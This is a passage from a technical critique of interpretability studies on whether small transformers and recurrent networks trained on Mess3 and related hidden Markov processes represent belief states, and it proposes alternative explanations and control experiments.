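They trained a separate one-layer transformer for each combination of *x* and α, on about 15 million tokens each, and recorded its activations on all sequences of up to ten tokens. At *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, attention closely followed the predicted decay and hardly depended on which tokens appeared. The value vectors formed three clusters in the predicted directions. The embeddings at the first two positions lay along the predicted lines but pointed the opposite way, a reversal they could not explain. The constrained fractal closely matched the activations for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and the mismatch grew outside that range.

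Simplex describes the recovered pictures as "straight up PCA", but the paper reports slightly rotating the components toward theoretically meaningful directions in some cases. The published variances suggest that choosing the right plane required some knowledge of the expected geometry. Mess3 is symmetric in its three tokens, so the two belief directions should have equal variance in a network that shares this symmetry. Their variances were roughly equal after the attention step, at 46 and 42 per cent of the total. In the final activations, the three largest components had 49, 27 and 21 per cent, and at α = 0.2 they had 96, 2 and 1 per cent. The component with 96 per cent is unlikely to be one of two belief directions with equal variance. It may reflect position, in which case the belief fractal lies in smaller components.

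The equation also predicts when one attention head will not be enough. If *x* is greater than one third, 1 − 3*x* is negative, so the contributions of successive past tokens must alternate in sign. At *x* = 0.5, the hidden state moves at every step, so evidence for state A now is evidence against A one step later, and the contributions must follow the pattern 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125. A single head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative, but two heads with opposite value vectors can if one handles even distances and the other odd ones. In the trained networks, a single head gave an incomplete belief geometry and worse predictions, and adding a second head fixed both. This is better evidence than the decay at *x* = 0.15, because Piotrowski and colleagues noticed that decay in trained networks before they adopted the equation.

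### How much a fading memory would match

For Mess3, the constrained update is itself a fading memory with ρ = 1 − 3*x*, with its points scaled about the centre by (3α − 1) ÷ 6*x*. Finding a fractal after the attention step is therefore not evidence against the fading-memory explanation. The rate ρ can distinguish the two explanations, because a generic fading memory could have any ρ, while under the constrained update the trained network's ρ must be 0.55 when *x* is 0.15 and must change when *x* does.

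The exact attention weights at early positions can distinguish the predicted pattern from an ordinary preference for nearby tokens. Suppose attention simply decayed by a factor of 0.55 per place and was then rescaled to sum to 1 at each position. The first token would get a weight of 0.355 from the second position and 0.163 from the third, a ratio of 0.46. The constrained update requires a ratio of 0.55.

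Piotrowski and colleagues report no untrained or shuffled control. An untrained network with small weights attends almost uniformly, so it would probably fail these tests. A network that had learned only pairwise relations between tokens would be much harder to rule out. At *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, an A raises the probability that the next token is A from 0.333 to 0.392. An A one place further back, taken alone, raises it to 0.366, and an A two places further back raises it to 0.351. Each increase over 0.333 is 0.55 times the one before. A network that added up these pairwise effects would have the same attention decay, triangle of value vectors and fractal, and would also need a second head when *x* exceeds one third.

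The match therefore shows that training adjusted the network's memory to the process, but not that the network represents hidden states. Mess3 cannot separate these two possibilities, because its beliefs and next-token predictions contain the same information. RRXOR could separate them, but its constrained update includes no contribution from any earlier token, because no single earlier token is informative by itself. The equation also does not describe how the rest of the layer transforms the constrained fractal into the belief fractal. In the published version of the paper, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the analysis to deeper networks and find that later layers refine the first layer's result.

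### Separate planes for separate processes

In the 2026 experiment with five merged processes, Shai and colleagues predicted that the activations would span 10 dimensions if the network tracked each process separately (two per process) and 242 (3⁵ − 1) if it tracked every joint combination of their states. Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that beliefs about them stay independent after the observer sees the tokens.

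Joint beliefs would vary unevenly across their 242 dimensions, so about 135 would be enough to hold 95 per cent of their variance. The untrained network needed about 100 of its 120 dimensions to hold the same share of its variance. During training, the number of dimensions needed fell below 10, then settled at 11. It also fell to about 10 when each process's parameters depended on the sub-tokens emitted by the processes before it. Recurrent networks followed the prediction less exactly. One with 32 units needed about 10 dimensions, but one with 64 needed about 16.

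Shai and colleagues also predicted that the five processes would occupy perpendicular planes. To find the directions used by one process, they varied its sub-tokens while holding the other four processes fixed, subtracted the average for each fixed background, and applied principal component analysis. The five processes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled. Shai and colleagues interpret this small difference as near-orthogonality, but dimensions add up whenever the spaces are linearly independent, even if they are far from perpendicular, just as two lines 10 degrees apart span a plane.

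Their second measure does test angles, running from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 1 for complete overlap. They compared it with an ensemble of untrained networks. Training greatly reduced the overlap between all ten pairs of processes, but only for the two leading components of each. Random planes would be a useful second null. In 120 dimensions, two random planes have an average overlap of 0.017, so separate planes are nearly perpendicular by default. In the 12 dimensions that the trained network mainly uses, the average would be 0.17, and only an overlap well below that would suggest that training made the planes more perpendicular.

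The low dimension count rules out joint tracking and an untrained network, but a network that only separated the current sub-tokens could also produce it. The trained embeddings have about 12 important directions, the number that three triangles and two tetrahedra of sub-tokens require. The network must have learned this structure, but the structure describes tokens rather than beliefs. A measured value of 11 cannot distinguish 10 belief dimensions from 12 sub-token dimensions.

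Better evidence for beliefs comes from the two leading components of each process. A regression restricted to these components recovered most of each belief geometry, so the shape does not depend on low-variance directions. But the three copies of Mess3 used *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, as in the worked example. At that setting, a fading memory comes close to the exact belief, and the latest sub-token alone explains more than three quarters of the variance in beliefs. Shai and colleagues report no baseline that uses the latest sub-tokens or a fading memory of sub-tokens.

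Shai and colleagues also replaced a share of the tokens with random ones, which makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. At every noise level, up to half of all tokens, the networks' activations first fell to about 10 dimensions within hundreds of training steps, and with more noise they later expanded. Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias toward separate representations. It could also happen because the networks learn the strongest correlations first, which are between sub-tokens of the same process. Comparing early checkpoints with a readout that only adds up single-token effects would show whether the networks tracked beliefs at that stage.

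### Cones that follow the evidence

Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, trained a four-layer transformer on a mixture of two Mess3 processes with different parameters. Each sequence of 127 tokens came entirely from one process, chosen at random, and both processes used the same three tokens. An ideal observer has to work out which process is active as well as its hidden state. If *w* is the probability of the first process, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the beliefs within each process, the full belief has six entries:

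(*w* × *b*₁, (1 − *w*) × *b*₂).

For each new token, the observer multiplies *w* by the token's probability under the first process and 1 − *w* by its probability under the second, then rescales the two products to sum to 1. Suppose the first process has the 2024 parameters, the second has *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, and they start out equally likely. After one A, the probability of another A is 0.674 under the first process and 0.392 under the second. If the next token is A, *w* rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the full belief is (0.616, 0.008, 0.008) for the first process and (0.270, 0.049, 0.049) for the second. If the next token is B, *w* falls to 0.35.

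The three entries for each process form its usual triangle, scaled by the probability of that process. Triangles of all sizes make a cone, with its tip at probability zero and the full-size fractal at probability one. As evidence for one process accumulates, points move toward the wide end of its cone and toward the tip of the other process's cone.

Ray and colleagues found both cones with a linear probe. The probe's R² on held-out sequences was about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. They note that the geometry is clearest when the initial weights are small. An untrained network with small weights also retains little information about token order, so larger random weights might give a more demanding control.

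Next-token predictions cannot explain the result, because they vary in two dimensions while the beliefs vary in five. A stronger reason is that swapping the names of the tokens changes the next-token probabilities but leaves *w* the same. By this symmetry, a linear readout of those probabilities explains none of the variance in *w*. The sizes of the cones must come from other information in the activations.

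That information might be simple token statistics. In the example above, the first process repeats its previous token 67 per cent of the time and the second 39 per cent, so a running count of repeats would usually identify the active process. The obvious history baseline combines this count with the last few tokens, but Ray and colleagues don't report a comparison with it. But the network would have to multiply each belief by the probability of its process to produce cones under a linear probe. In a footnote, Ray and colleagues describe an alternative that keeps *w* separate from two full-size beliefs and also takes five dimensions. Fitting probes for both arrangements would show which one the activations match better.

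The active process usually becomes clearer as a sequence goes on, so the size of a cone could partly reflect position. Ray and colleagues found that activations filled fewer dimensions when the observer was more certain which process was active. Selecting late positions instead gave a similar but noisier result. To separate evidence from position, researchers could compare sequences of the same length, especially misleading ones. If a sequence from the first process happens to look like one from the second, the theory predicts that the second cone will be larger, which neither position nor the true source would explain.

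### Changing the process

Shai and colleagues (2024) matched a single fractal, which many explanations can match in part. Changing a parameter of the process tests each explanation further. All Mess3 settings allow the same sequences, so a fixed set of random weights, token embeddings or a fading memory with fixed ρ gives each sequence the same activations at every setting. If a trained network's activations change with the parameters as the calculated belief states do, none of these can be the whole explanation.

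| Probability of moving to each other state, *x* | Decay per token, 1 − 3*x* | Contribution three places back, relative to the latest token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.125 |

Varying α tests whether the shape after attention depends only on *x*, as the constrained update predicts. In that update, α changes the size of the intermediate fractal and turns it upside down when α is below one third, but does not otherwise change its shape. The final belief fractal depends on both parameters. Piotrowski and colleagues found a growing mismatch outside the middle range of α, which means that the shape after attention did change with α, so the equation leaves something out.

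Probes complicate these tests because fitting a probe to different beliefs produces different pictures, even on an untrained network. Researchers can avoid this by fitting a probe on every network for each setting's beliefs, then comparing networks on the same target. The network trained on the matching process should have the lowest error. With five settings, there are 120 ways to pair networks with targets, so if training made no difference, the correct pairing would have the lowest total error one time in 120.

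The same logic works for changes other than those to numerical parameters, such as the uniform jumps of the control in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*.

A network that had learned only short patterns would also respond to a change of parameters, because the patterns change too. Researchers can prevent this by changing the parameters in a way that keeps the short patterns fixed. In Mess3, the probability that a token repeats the previous one is

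1/3 + (3α − 1)²(1 − 3*x*) ÷ 6.

In Mess3, the probability that a token repeats the previous one is 0.392 both for α = 0.6 with *x* = 0.15 and for α = 0.548 with *x* = 0.05. The two processes have the same frequencies for single tokens and adjacent pairs, so a network that learned only those frequencies should treat them alike. But after A, A and B, the correct belief is (0.383, 0.463, 0.154) for the first process, which favours state B, and (0.534, 0.330, 0.136) for the second, which favours state A. If networks trained on the two processes reproduced this difference, they must have learned from patterns longer than two tokens. Mess3 has only two parameters, so matching the frequencies of longer sequences as well would require a larger family of processes.
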